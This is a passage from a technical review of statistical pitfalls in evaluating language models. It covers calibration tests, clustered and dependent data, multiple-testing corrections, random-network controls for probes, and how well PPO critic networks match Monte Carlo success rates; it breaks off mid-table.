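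The small-sample bias of expected calibration error (ECE) matters less when a model is badly calibrated. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew subsets of different sizes from 771 test items on gender bias and computed the ECE of a language model, DeepSeek-8B, on each. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 understates the variation between independent samples because any two subsets of 500 from the same 771 items must overlap. Fresh samples of 500 would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

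### Consistency resampling

Since a perfect model has a positive ECE, a researcher needs to know how large an ECE to expect from one. *Consistency resampling* estimates this by simulation. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version.

1. Compute the ECE of the real predictions and outcomes.
2. Keep every prediction and draw a new outcome for it. A prediction of 0.8 becomes a success with probability 0.8 and a failure with probability 0.2.
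3. Compute the ECE of the predictions with these artificial outcomes, using the same binning rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 1,000.
5. Take as the p-value the share of artificial ECEs that exceed the real one.

The artificial outcomes are generated as if the predictions were exactly right, so their ECEs show how much calibration error chance alone can produce. In a small example with three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues observed a calibration error of 0.1787. About 16 in 1,000 artificial datasets had a larger error, which gives a p-value of 0.016. If none of 1,000 artificial values exceeds the real one, the researcher should report a p-value below about 0.001, not zero.

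The procedure works with any calibration measure, including the Brier score, and any binning rule. It does not remove the bias of ECE, but chance contributes to both the real and artificial values, so the comparison is fair. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who proposed using the method to test for perfect calibration, also resample the predictions. Their version accounts for the different cases another test set would have contained, while the simpler version treats the observed predictions as fixed.

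Because the expected ECE depends on the predictions, a model with a smaller ECE can fail the test while one with a larger ECE passes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme example with one case, one bin and two equally common classes. A model that always predicts the right class with certainty has an ECE of 0, while one that always assigns 0.5 to each class has an ECE of 0.5, whichever class occurs. Both are perfectly calibrated, so it would be a mistake to rank them by ECE.

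A model can fail a calibration test and still predict well. Vaicenavicius and colleagues tracked a small network as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The versions with the best log-likelihood, a score that rewards both calibration and discrimination, failed the test quite consistently.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Medical statisticians have long used a test that needs no simulation. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test sorts cases by predicted probability, usually into ten groups of equal size, and compares the observed number of successes O in each group with the expected number E, which is the sum of the predictions. With n cases and an average prediction of p̄ in a group, the statistic is

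H = Σ (O − E)² / (n · p̄ · (1 − p̄))

Each term is approximately the square of the z-value in the hand calculation. For the 200 answers at 0.8, O is 148 and E is 160, so the term is 144/32 = 4.5, or 2.12². If the model is calibrated and the groups are large enough, H approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. When a researcher tests a regression on the data she used to fit it, the distribution has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are groups. For predictions fixed in advance, such as those of an existing language model, it has one degree of freedom per group.

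The result can depend heavily on how the predictions are grouped. Suppose 66 of 100 answers given a probability of 0.75 are right, and 94 of 100 given 0.85. As separate groups they contribute 4.32 and 6.35, so H is 10.67 and the p-value is 0.005. As a single group they have 160 right answers, the number expected, so H is 0 and the p-value is 1. When many predictions are equal, software packages can place the group boundaries differently and so give different p-values for the same data.

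Small groups are another weakness, because the chi-squared approximation is unreliable when expected counts are low. Silva Filho and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.0003 from a multi-class version of the test, on the same example for which resampling gave 0.016. Two thirds of their statistic comes from one cell, where the expected count was 0.4 and the observed count was 3. They present the calculation only as an illustration and cite experiments in which the multi-class test had satisfactory power with more than 400 cases.

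Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, compares about 30 tests, including several variants of Hosmer-Lemeshow. The limitations he lists for Hosmer-Lemeshow include sensitivity to the grouping, a lack of power against some faults, and a tendency to reject in large samples. He concludes that even the better tests are not enough on their own and that researchers should also inspect a calibration plot.

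### T-Cal

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, designed a test that corrects for the contribution of chance and does not depend on one choice of bins. Write d = y − c for the difference between an outcome and its prediction. For right-or-wrong outcomes, up to a constant factor, their statistic is

T = Σ (n_bin/N) · [(average d)² − (Σd²)/n_bin²]

The first term in the brackets is the squared gap in a bin. Expanding it gives the product of the d values for every pair of cases in the bin, including each case paired with itself. These self-products, d², are never negative, so chance alone makes the squared gap positive. The second term removes the self-products. The remaining products, each from two different cases, average zero under perfect calibration because each d does, so T can be negative.

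For the group of answers at 0.8, the squared gap is 0.0036 at every sample size. With 50 answers, the correction is 0.0039, which leaves −0.0003 and shows no sign of a real gap. With 200 answers, the correction falls to 0.0010, which leaves 0.0026, or a gap of about 0.05. With 5,000 answers, the correction is negligible and the estimated gap is 0.06.

Without this correction, the statistic can be smaller for a miscalibrated model than for a perfectly calibrated one. Lee and colleagues showed that this happens on average, with enough data, for an underconfident model they constructed, whose true success rates were more extreme than its predictions. Outcomes are less random when success rates are more extreme, and in their example this lowered the statistic by more than the miscalibration raised it.

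Binned tests can miss large calibration errors when the errors cancel within a bin. For example, a model's success rate might be 0.1 above its prediction at 0.7001, 0.1 below it at 0.7002, and keep alternating this way. Any ordinary bin would contain both kinds of error. Narrower bins would reveal the pattern only if they contained enough cases, and for any finite sample, the errors could alternate too quickly to detect. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can guarantee detection if the gap between success rate and prediction only has to be a continuous function of the prediction. For errors of at least 0.1, every test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a worst-case miss rate of at least 95%, however large the sample.

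Detection therefore requires a limit on how quickly the gap can change. Lee and colleagues assume *Hölder smoothness*. If g(c) is the true success rate at prediction c minus c itself, the condition for an exponent s between 0 and 1 is

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|^s

for any two predictions a and b and some constant L. Nearby predictions must then have similar errors, so cases in a narrow bin can stand in for each other. Larger values of s describe smoother curves, and above 1 the condition applies to the curve's derivatives.

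For right-or-wrong outcomes, the smallest error that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s+1)), and T-Cal achieves this rate. When s = 1, the exponent is −0.4, so halving the detectable error takes about 5.7 times as much data. Halving it for a single group at a known prediction takes only four times as much. The best number of bins also grows with the sample. The formula gives 12 bins for 500 cases and 39 for 10,000, which is a reason not to use the customary 15 for every sample size.

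Because s is unknown in practice, the adaptive version of T-Cal runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects calibration if any run does. Each run uses a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. The false-alarm guarantee holds without the smoothness assumption, which affects only the test's ability to detect miscalibration. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds by consistency resampling because their theoretical thresholds are conservative.

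On simulated data with a rapidly alternating error, T-Cal missed far fewer faults than a test with fixed bins. It also beat a classical test that fits a logistic curve to the outcomes and checks whether its intercept is 0 and its slope is 1, as they would be for a calibrated model. But Lee and colleagues designed T-Cal for this kind of fault. The logistic test checks for predictions that are generally too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate, which are more plausible faults in a language model.

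The T-Cal paper also tests image classifiers after correcting their probabilities with standard methods. Among classifiers corrected with one of these methods and tested on 8,000 images, T-Cal rejected one with an ECE of 0.62% but not another with an ECE of 1.13%. The paper highlights a different pair, in which a classifier with an ECE of 1.84% passed and one with 1.57% failed. That comparison is weaker because the classifier that failed gave only a limited set of distinct probabilities, so it was tested with binomial tests instead of T-Cal.

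The smoothness assumption matters for critics and probes, whose outputs can take almost any value. It is unnecessary for a model that states its confidence only as 70%, 80% or 90%, because a researcher can test each value separately, as in the hand calculation, and correct for multiple tests.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives two calibration tests from a single rank-based measure. The first controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size, but it is often conservative and so can miss real miscalibration. The second relies on a large-sample approximation.

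### How many cases a test needs

Roelofs and colleagues simulated the power of tests based on ECE. They spread the predictions evenly between 0 and 1, varied the size of the miscalibration and allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. They measured miscalibration as a root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight than the usual average does. Detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the tests reliably detected only miscalibration above 10%. These limits applied to both ordinary ECE and their improved estimator, although the improved estimator missed miscalibration less often, especially below 10,000 cases.

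A simpler question takes less data. To check whether answers at a predicted probability p₀ have a different true success rate p₁, the approximate number of answers needed for 80% power is

n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| True success rate of answers at 0.8 | Gap | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.02 | about 3,200 |
| 0.74 | 0.06 | about 370 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | about 140 |

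These numbers are lower because every answer bears on the same gap. An ECE test divides the cases among many bins and ignores the direction of each gap. If a researcher mainly suspects general overconfidence, she can keep the direction by comparing the total number of successes with the sum of the predictions:

z = Σ(y − c) / √[Σ c(1 − c)]

This test uses all the data at once, but it cannot detect errors that cancel. Its statistic would be exactly zero for the answers at 0.75 and 0.85, whose calibration the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected when they were grouped separately. The choice of test should therefore depend on which kind of error would do harm. Estimates that are generally too high are enough to make a fixed cut-off for abstaining unreliable, while a critic's errors in opposite directions can distort the credit given to individual steps even if they average zero.

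### Large samples and small errors

A common objection to calibration tests is that they always reject the hypothesis of perfect calibration when the sample is large enough, because no real dataset matches a theoretical distribution exactly. Lane makes this point in his review of calibration metrics and recommends using the p-value to understand the data rather than to decide whether a model is calibrated.

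The objection is correct about the null hypothesis of perfect calibration. If 50,000 answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 79.5% of the time, the p-value is 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence of miscalibration. For the 50 answers given with 0.8 confidence that were right 74% of the time, the p-value was 0.29, although the observed gap was twelve times as large. Ranking the two faults by p-value would wrongly put the smaller gap first.

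Reporting the size of the error with an interval solves this. The gap for the 50,000 answers has a 95% interval of 0.0015 to 0.0085, so it is real but too small to matter for most purposes. The interval for the 50 answers is −0.041 to 0.196, so the gap could be harmless or serious, and the researcher needs more data.

The method of computing the interval matters when success rates are close to 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's success rate on a question by sampling many answers to it. It warns that the simplest interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can be too narrow or extend below 0 or above 1. If all 20 sampled answers are right, this interval has zero width at 100%. For the same 20 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. It is a standard alternative, and the table for 50, 200 and 5,000 answers uses it.

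Intervals for ECE need extra care because chance variation in the data already inflates ECE, and the ordinary bootstrap inflates it further by resampling. Separate intervals for the gap between mean prediction and mean outcome in each bin avoid this and show which bins are miscalibrated.

Another solution is to test whether the error exceeds a tolerance instead of whether it is zero. *Recipes for Calibration Checks* includes a version that allows a margin set by engineers, and a one-sided version that ignores overly cautious predictions. The one-sided test suits a safety check, but a critic's values can still mislead training if they are too low in some states.

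A test's tolerance for miscalibration should depend on the consequences of an error, but two published tests set it in other ways. Ebrahim describes a modified Hosmer-Lemeshow test for large samples, whose default tolerance is the misfit that would give a p-value of 0.05 with a million cases. With ten groups and predictions near 0.8, that is a gap of about 0.001 between predicted and observed rates, so the default still rejects many models that are good enough in practice. Lee and colleagues extend T-Cal to a null hypothesis of small error, but the error they allow shrinks as the sample grows.

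A tolerance can also support a claim of good calibration, which a large p-value cannot do. The claim requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. If the prediction is 0.8 for each of 50 answers and exactly 40 are right, the p-value is 1, but the interval for the success rate runs from 0.67 to 0.89. This is too wide to establish that the prediction is within 0.05 of the truth. Establishing that would take about 290 answers, even if exactly 80% of them were right.

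## When p-values mislead: dependent data and many tests

The formulas behind these p-values assume independent cases, and the states of a single response are far from independent. A critic gives a value to each of the 500 states in a 500-token response, but the response ends in one right or wrong answer, which serves as the outcome for all 500. Neighbouring states also differ by only one token, so they usually get almost the same value.

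Suppose a researcher collects 200 responses of 500 tokens each and finds a correlation of 0.05 between value and outcome. If she treats the 100,000 token states as independent cases, t is about 16 and the p-value is far below 0.001. If she treats the 200 responses as the cases, t is 0.70 and the p-value is about 0.5. The second calculation is approximately correct when the value hardly changes within a response.

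Treating states from the same response as independent can also make a calibrated critic look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated critic gives 0.8 to every state, and by chance 154 of the 200 responses are right, or 77%. A test that counts each response once gives a z of −1.06, which is unremarkable. If the test instead counts every state as a separate outcome, z is about −24, and the researcher would wrongly report severe overconfidence. Consistency resampling has the same problem if it draws a separate artificial outcome for each state. The simplest safeguard is to test one state per response, such as the state after 100 tokens.

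### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For the association between value and outcome it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ_V·ρ_R

Here m is the number of states per response, ρ_V is the correlation between the values of two states in the same response, and ρ_R is the same correlation for their outcomes. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives the formula for regressions on grouped economic data. Dividing the number of states by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

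When every state inherits the final outcome of its response, ρ_R is 1 and the result depends on ρ_V. For the 200 responses with r = 0.05:

| ρ_V | Design effect | Effective sample size | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 15.8 | far below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 51 | about 1,960 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 250 | about 400 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

A critic whose estimates stay flat within a response belongs in the last row. But even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Cameron and Miller describe Brent Moulton's study of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. Within a state, the unexplained parts of people's earnings had a correlation of only 0.032. With an average of 387 people per state, the design effect for a state-level predictor was 13.3, so the true standard errors were 3.7 times the reported ones.

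Responses also differ in length, which reduces the effective sample size further. For unequal groups, the formula replaces m with the average size plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. If the 200 responses average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, the design effect in the last row doubles to 1,000 and the effective sample size falls to 100, because a few long responses dominate the result. Averaging the values within each response first gives every response the same weight.

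Using the number of responses as the sample size can also be too cautious. If the researcher has a Monte Carlo reference for every state, the outcomes differ within a response, and she can test whether the critic's estimates rise and fall with them. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) illustrates the difference between comparisons across and within clusters, using 40 simulated clusters of 10 observations. When the predictor was constant within each cluster, the true variance of the estimate was 7.94 times the variance calculated by assuming independence. When the predictor varied only within clusters, the ratio was 0.23, because whatever the members of a cluster had in common cancelled out.

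### Responses to the same prompt

Responses to the same prompt are dependent because they share its difficulty. Suppose the 200 responses are eight attempts at each of 25 problems. If the within-problem correlation is 0.9 for the average value and 0.5 for the outcome, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.15, so the 200 responses provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports that it had wrongly treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. The within-prompt correlation was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716, so the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept its direction in a reanalysis by prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem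 by treating each prompt, with its paraphrases and all the text generated from them, as one unit. In one of its experiments, counting every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction from the social sciences to language-model testing. It adds the products of deviations for every pair of answers in the same cluster to the usual variance of the average score:

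SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_clusters Σ_(i≠j) (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10. The size of the correction is hard to guess without computing it. When a model answers the same question several times, Miller advises averaging those answers first and then computing the standard error across questions.

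The clustered formula needs many clusters because it estimates the variation between them from the data. According to Cameron and Miller, it starts to become unreliable somewhere between 20 and 50 clusters, depending on the case. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied to Evan Miller with simulations in which both the ordinary and the clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that explicitly estimates the spread between clusters.

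*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of dependent data on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the average score between draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%. The best remedy was to estimate the within-template correlation from other problems and use it to widen the intervals, which brought coverage for average accuracy to between 93% and 98%. A researcher with ten prompts can't fix the problem by sampling more responses to each.

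### The action-value neurons

Neuroscientists had a long dispute over the same kind of error, with successive trials in place of successive tokens. An *action value* is the reward an animal expects from one particular action. In a typical experiment, a rat or monkey chooses repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. Researchers estimate the animal's two action values from its choices and rewards. After each trial, they move the value Q of the chosen action a fraction α of the way towards the reward R:

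Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

They then regress a neuron's spike count in each trial on the two values. If exactly one coefficient is significant, they classify the cell as an action-value neuron. Several prominent studies used such methods to report that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the standard analysis on 20,000 simulated neurons that could not represent anything. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount in each trial. They paired each neuron with the action values from an unrelated simulated learner. The analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when two tests at the 5% level should have produced about 10% by chance. It also classified 42% of simulated neurons that did follow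 an action value, so the percentage classified could not distinguish the two groups.

The cause is that both series change slowly. A learner's value stays high for dozens of trials and then low for dozens more. A drifting firing rate also stays high or low for long stretches, and over a few such stretches the two often rise and fall together by chance. The test treats every trial as independent evidence, so it underestimates how much the regression coefficient varies by chance. When the firing rate did not drift, the share of false hits fell to slightly under 10%, as expected by chance. As with the design effect, the error arises only when nearby trials are correlated in both series.

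More data does not help. Doubling the number of blocks did not lower the share of false hits, and for random walks, theory predicts that this share grows with the number of trials. With more trials, a smaller correlation coefficient is enough for significance, but the coefficients that arise by chance do not shrink at the same rate.

A random walk may drift more than real neurons do, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein repeated the analysis on recordings, again using action values from unrelated simulations. They got false hits in 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

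To correct for this, they used a permutation test that compared each neuron's t-value for the action values of its own session with its t-values for those of other sessions. A neuron that really follows an action value should fit its own session unusually well, whereas a drifting neuron should fit all sessions about equally. The test reduced false positives among random-walk neurons to the 10% expected by chance and still detected 29% of the simulated action-value neurons. In the basal ganglia recordings, it found action values in 3.6% of cases, compared with 32% for the ordinary regression at a 1% threshold.

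They found a second fault, which would remain even if every trial were independent. They simulated neurons that followed the probability of choosing one option, in a learner that never computed action values. The standard method classified 38% of these as action-value neurons. The choice probability depended on both options, but because the data were noisy, often only one of the two coefficients was significant. The method then assumed the other coefficient was zero because it was not significant.

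Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a reanalysis of their own earlier recordings, mostly from 27 rats. They used four tests that preserve the slow changes in the data:

- Session permutation pairs each neuron with behaviour from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done.
- The pseudosession test pairs it with simulated behaviour from a learning model fitted to the same animal.
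- Fourier phase randomisation splits the neuron's activity into waves, keeps their strengths and shuffles their timing, which creates artificial activity with the same amount of drift.
- A variant of the Fourier method also keeps the original distribution of spike counts.

All four tests gave about 5% false positives, the intended rate, when first checked on simulated neurons that had no link to value but drifted about as much as the real ones. The ordinary t-test gave just over 10%, which was too many but far fewer than the 42% for random walks, where the intended rate was 10%.

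On the real recordings, the pseudosession test and both Fourier tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain area examined except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found somewhat fewer, but still significantly more than chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test was too strict for their data. All their sessions had similar blocks, and the better option switched sides at each new block, so the action values of one session often resembled or mirrored those of another. A neuron that truly followed value would therefore also fit the action values from other sessions well. On the second fault, they found that many neurons responded to a mixture of action values, their sum and their difference, so few neurons may be pure action-value neurons.

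The two teams analysed different recordings, so both could be right about their own. Shin and colleagues make a good case that some value signals are real, but their reanalysis also confirms that the ordinary test overstated them. Guido Meijer, a neuroscientist, demonstrated the error in 2021 by correlating the activity of mouse neurons with the price of cryptocurrency. 70% of the neurons appeared to correlate with the price, according to The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* now uses pseudosessions to guard against such results.

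### Shuffling and resampling whole responses

For a language model, the response takes the place of the session. A researcher can test for an association between value and outcome as follows.

1. Compute the correlation over all states.
2. Keep the values of each response in their original order, and shuffle the final outcomes between responses to the same prompt.
3. Recompute the correlation, and repeat the shuffle B times.
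4. Take as the p-value (1 + the number of shuffled correlations at least as far from zero as the real one) / (B + 1).

Each shuffled dataset has the same runs of similar values as the real one, so the test needs no estimate of ρ_V. Shuffling the outcomes of individual tokens would destroy those runs and bring back the false precision. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* gives the exact null hypothesis of the session version, which is that the whole history of neural activity is independent of the whole sequence of behaviour. The corresponding hypothesis here is that, for a given prompt, the sequence of values is unrelated to whether the attempt succeeds.

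This test is demanding because a critic that only distinguishes hard problems from easy ones will fail it. Prompts whose attempts all succeed or all fail contribute no evidence. A researcher who also wants to measure how well the critic identifies hard problems can instead swap whole sets of outcomes between prompts, provided each prompt has the same number of attempts.

A complaint similar to the one about session permutation applies to tests of a critic. Suppose a researcher compares a critic with Monte Carlo references at every state, and both usually rise towards the end of a response. The critic will then correlate well even with the references of another response. Swapping references between responses tests whether the critic does better than this common trend. This is the right test of whether the critic responds to events in a particular solution, but it is too strict if the trend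 itself is of interest.

To get a confidence interval, the researcher bootstraps whole responses, keeping all the states of each one she draws. If there are several responses per prompt, she draws whole prompts. If there is only one very long run, she has no other runs to swap it with. *Independence Testing for Multivariate Time Series* (2019) shuffles blocks of consecutive time points in such cases. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, which is difficult if a signal drifts over the entire run.

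### Many tests

Even valid p-values mislead when there are many of them. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. If a researcher tests 5,120 neurons of a language model and none are related to success, she should still expect about 256 to be "significant". A search by this standard will therefore turn up apparent value neurons whether or not real ones exist. The problem is harder to notice when the tests are few and varied. If she checks a calibrated critic for faults in 20 independent ways, such as by subject, response length and position, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

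The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 20 checks, the threshold becomes 0.0025. For 5,120 neurons, it becomes about 0.00001. With 200 independent responses, a neuron would then need a correlation of about 0.31 to pass, compared with 0.14 for a single test, so weak but real signals would fail.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the hits. The researcher sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/M, and counts the first k as hits. If 100 of the 5,120 neurons pass, the threshold is about 0.001, and on average no more than about 5% of such hits should be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

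Neither correction repairs p-values that are already wrong. In Meijer's study, a large fraction of neurons still correlated with the cryptocurrency price after a Bonferroni correction, because each test had ignored the slow drift. The dependence has to be dealt with before correcting for multiple tests. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), a study of the attention heads that language models use to look up earlier text, does both. It shuffles head labels only within layers, because heads in the same layer share their inputs, and then applies Benjamini-Hochberg across the four models it tests.

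Selection also inflates the size of an effect. Among 5,120 independent and unrelated neurons tested on 200 responses, the strongest would typically have a correlation with success of about 0.27 or −0.27. On 200 new responses, its expected correlation is zero. A researcher should therefore choose the neuron, layer or subgroup on one set of prompts and measure the effect on a separate, unused set. Splitting the data by token or by response is not enough, because attempts at the same problem would appear in both sets.

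### Random-network controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Across 300 film reviews, some components of the network's hidden states correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. The paper notes that none of these correlations would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

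Probes are a harder case, because a probe on a random network can predict better than chance on new data. The words of the input reach the hidden states even through random weights, and the probe can learn from them. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random ones. A researcher runs the full analysis on B networks with the same design and random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

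With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks. The trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that training added nothing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. For the location of places, the researchers used the small model Pythia-160m and randomised everything except its embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained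 model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well on standard quality measures as those from trained networks.

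A probe for value needs this control because the wording of a problem often indicates its difficulty. A probe on a random network might predict success fairly well from the length of the question or the presence of an integral sign. If the probe on the trained policy does no better, there is little reason to think the policy computes its own chance of success. The probe's probabilities could still be calibrated, and a system could use them to decide when to abstain.

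## Critic networks compared with measured success rates

The most direct check on a critic is to return the policy to one state, let it continue from there many times and average the rewards. This average is a *Monte Carlo reference* for the state's value. Researchers have compared critics with such references at thousands of states. On average, ordinary critics came about as close to the measured success rate as a simple average over attempts at the same problem, but they missed most of the changes in that rate within a response.

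### The Monte Carlo reference and its noise

The measured success rate equals the true value V on average if the continuations come from the same policy with the same sampling settings. With K continuations, its standard deviation is √(V(1 − V)/K), which is largest when V is 0.5. At that value, a rate measured from 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would appear to have an average error of 0.09.

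The noise also lowers any correlation with the reference. The drop is small when the true values cover the whole range from 0 to 1, but large when the compared states have similar values, as states in one response often do.

| Continuations per state | Average error of the reference at 0.5 | Perfect critic's correlation, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Perfect critic's correlation, values around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 | Chance that two references show the right direction of a change of 0.05 |
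|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 62% |
| 128 | 0.035 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 79% |
| 256 | 0.025 | above 0.99 | 0.85 | 87% |

The last column assumes values near 0.5. A measured change is the difference between two noisy references, so its variance is the sum of theirs, and studying changes takes many more continuations per state than studying the values themselves.

Sampling takes less compute if it stops once a state's success rate has been estimated precisely enough. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with 128 continuations per state and adds 64 at a time, up to 256, stopping early if the 95% interval for the success rate extends no more than 0.04 to either side. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the standard training method that uses a critic.) States with success rates near 0.5 would need about 600 continuations for an interval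 that narrow, so they reach the cap first and have the noisiest estimates.

### The level of the value

The first detailed comparison for language models dates from 2024. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step of DeepSeekMath 7B, a mathematics model, on competition problems. It counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the success rate measured from those continuations. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training. Even a perfect critic would have scored below 100%, because at a true value of 0.5 the measured rate falls within 0.05 of the truth only about 88% of the time. But the critic's errors were much larger than this sampling noise could explain. It often gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to states from which it nearly always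 did. The errors grew towards the end of a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

VinePPO replaces the critic with the average reward of a few continuations, nine by default, and it scored 70% to 90% on the same measure. An average of nine rewards is always a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 lies within 0.05 of 0.5. Most of the tested states must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, so the critic's 65% mainly reflects how often it recognised those states.

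Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested how well the critic ranked steps, by sampling five possible next steps from one state and checking whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest reference value. Random choice would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. Most steps hardly change the value, so noise in the reference values may have determined which step ranked highest in some cases. But VinePPO's estimates did consistently well on the same test, so there were real differences in value between steps.

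The usual measure of a critic's quality is *explained variance*, which is 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R) for an estimate V and the reward R. The critic's explained variance ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across tasks, and Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as evidence that they had trained it properly.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, compared critics with a much simpler estimate, the average reward of 40 attempts at the same problem. GRPO uses this kind of baseline. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark holds the policy fixed, trains a critic on the policy's attempts and measures the average absolute error against reference values from 20 continuations of each state. The first version used about 5,000 states from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems.

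| Estimate | Error with λ = 0.95 | Error with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on unseen data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic on its own training data | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Group average (does not use λ) | 0.164 | 0.164 |

These figures come from the paper's comparison of the two λ settings. A second table, which adds a new method, lists 0.158 for the critic on its training data but does not specify λ. In both tables, the critic had little or no advantage over the group average on unseen data and only a small one on its training data. Its estimates were also nearly the same as the group average in most states.

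Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a larger policy in five domains and added estimates from one and two continuations.

| Estimate | Number-heavy mathematics | General mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic on its training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| One continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
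| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

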